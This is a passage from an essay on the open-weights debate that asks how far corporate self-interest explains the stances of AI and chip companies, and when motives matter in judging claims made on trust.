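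Others have made narrower accusations. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that closed laboratories stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models, and that David Sacks saw a risk of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz quoted jokes that Nvidia and Microsoft praise openness but have not published Nvidia's chip software or Windows. He thought the signers of the July letter wanted to make other companies' products cheap while protecting their own. Platformer observed that Zuckerberg's August proposals would benefit Meta through faster data center approvals and chip controls that hold back its Chinese rivals.

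Explanations based on self-interest are often plausible and hard to refute. Within days of Axios describing OpenAI as an opponent of open models, the company signed the letter supporting them. Mowshowitz explained that OpenAI gave up nothing by signing. He may be right, but if self-interest explains both opposing and endorsing open weights, citing it does little to explain why a company did either. Positions that go against a company's interests are better evidence of its motives. Amodei, for example, opposed a ban on Chinese models that would have shielded Anthropic from competitors. This is some evidence that he is not simply protecting Anthropic's sales, although the action he wants against distillation would help the company.

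Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who gains from it. Nvidia would sell more chips if open models spread, and it may also be true that a hospital is safer with a model it controls. Dismissing arguments because of their advocates' motives would rule out nearly every case in this dispute. Artzi was cynical about the interests involved but took arguments on both sides seriously. He accepted that safeguards on closed models can fail, but thought there was a difference between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet. He also thought open models could protect privacy and limit the concentration of power.

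Motives matter when the evidence is someone's word. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records of fraudulent accounts or the unpublished details of a company's safety tests, so they have reason to want confirmation from someone with less at stake, such as AISI. The same caution applies to *AI is Oil, Not God*, an essay in the newsletter Not Boring. It argues that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Nvidia's Jensen Huang would not support open weights so publicly, even with a short-term incentive, if they had seen signs that AI might take over the world. But they could have supported open weights for the money without looking closely at that danger.

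A company's interests also help predict what it will do next, as Meta's changes of direction suggest. Someone who values decentralization for its own sake would still want open weights after publishing them stopped being profitable, but cannot rely on Meta or Nvidia to supply them.
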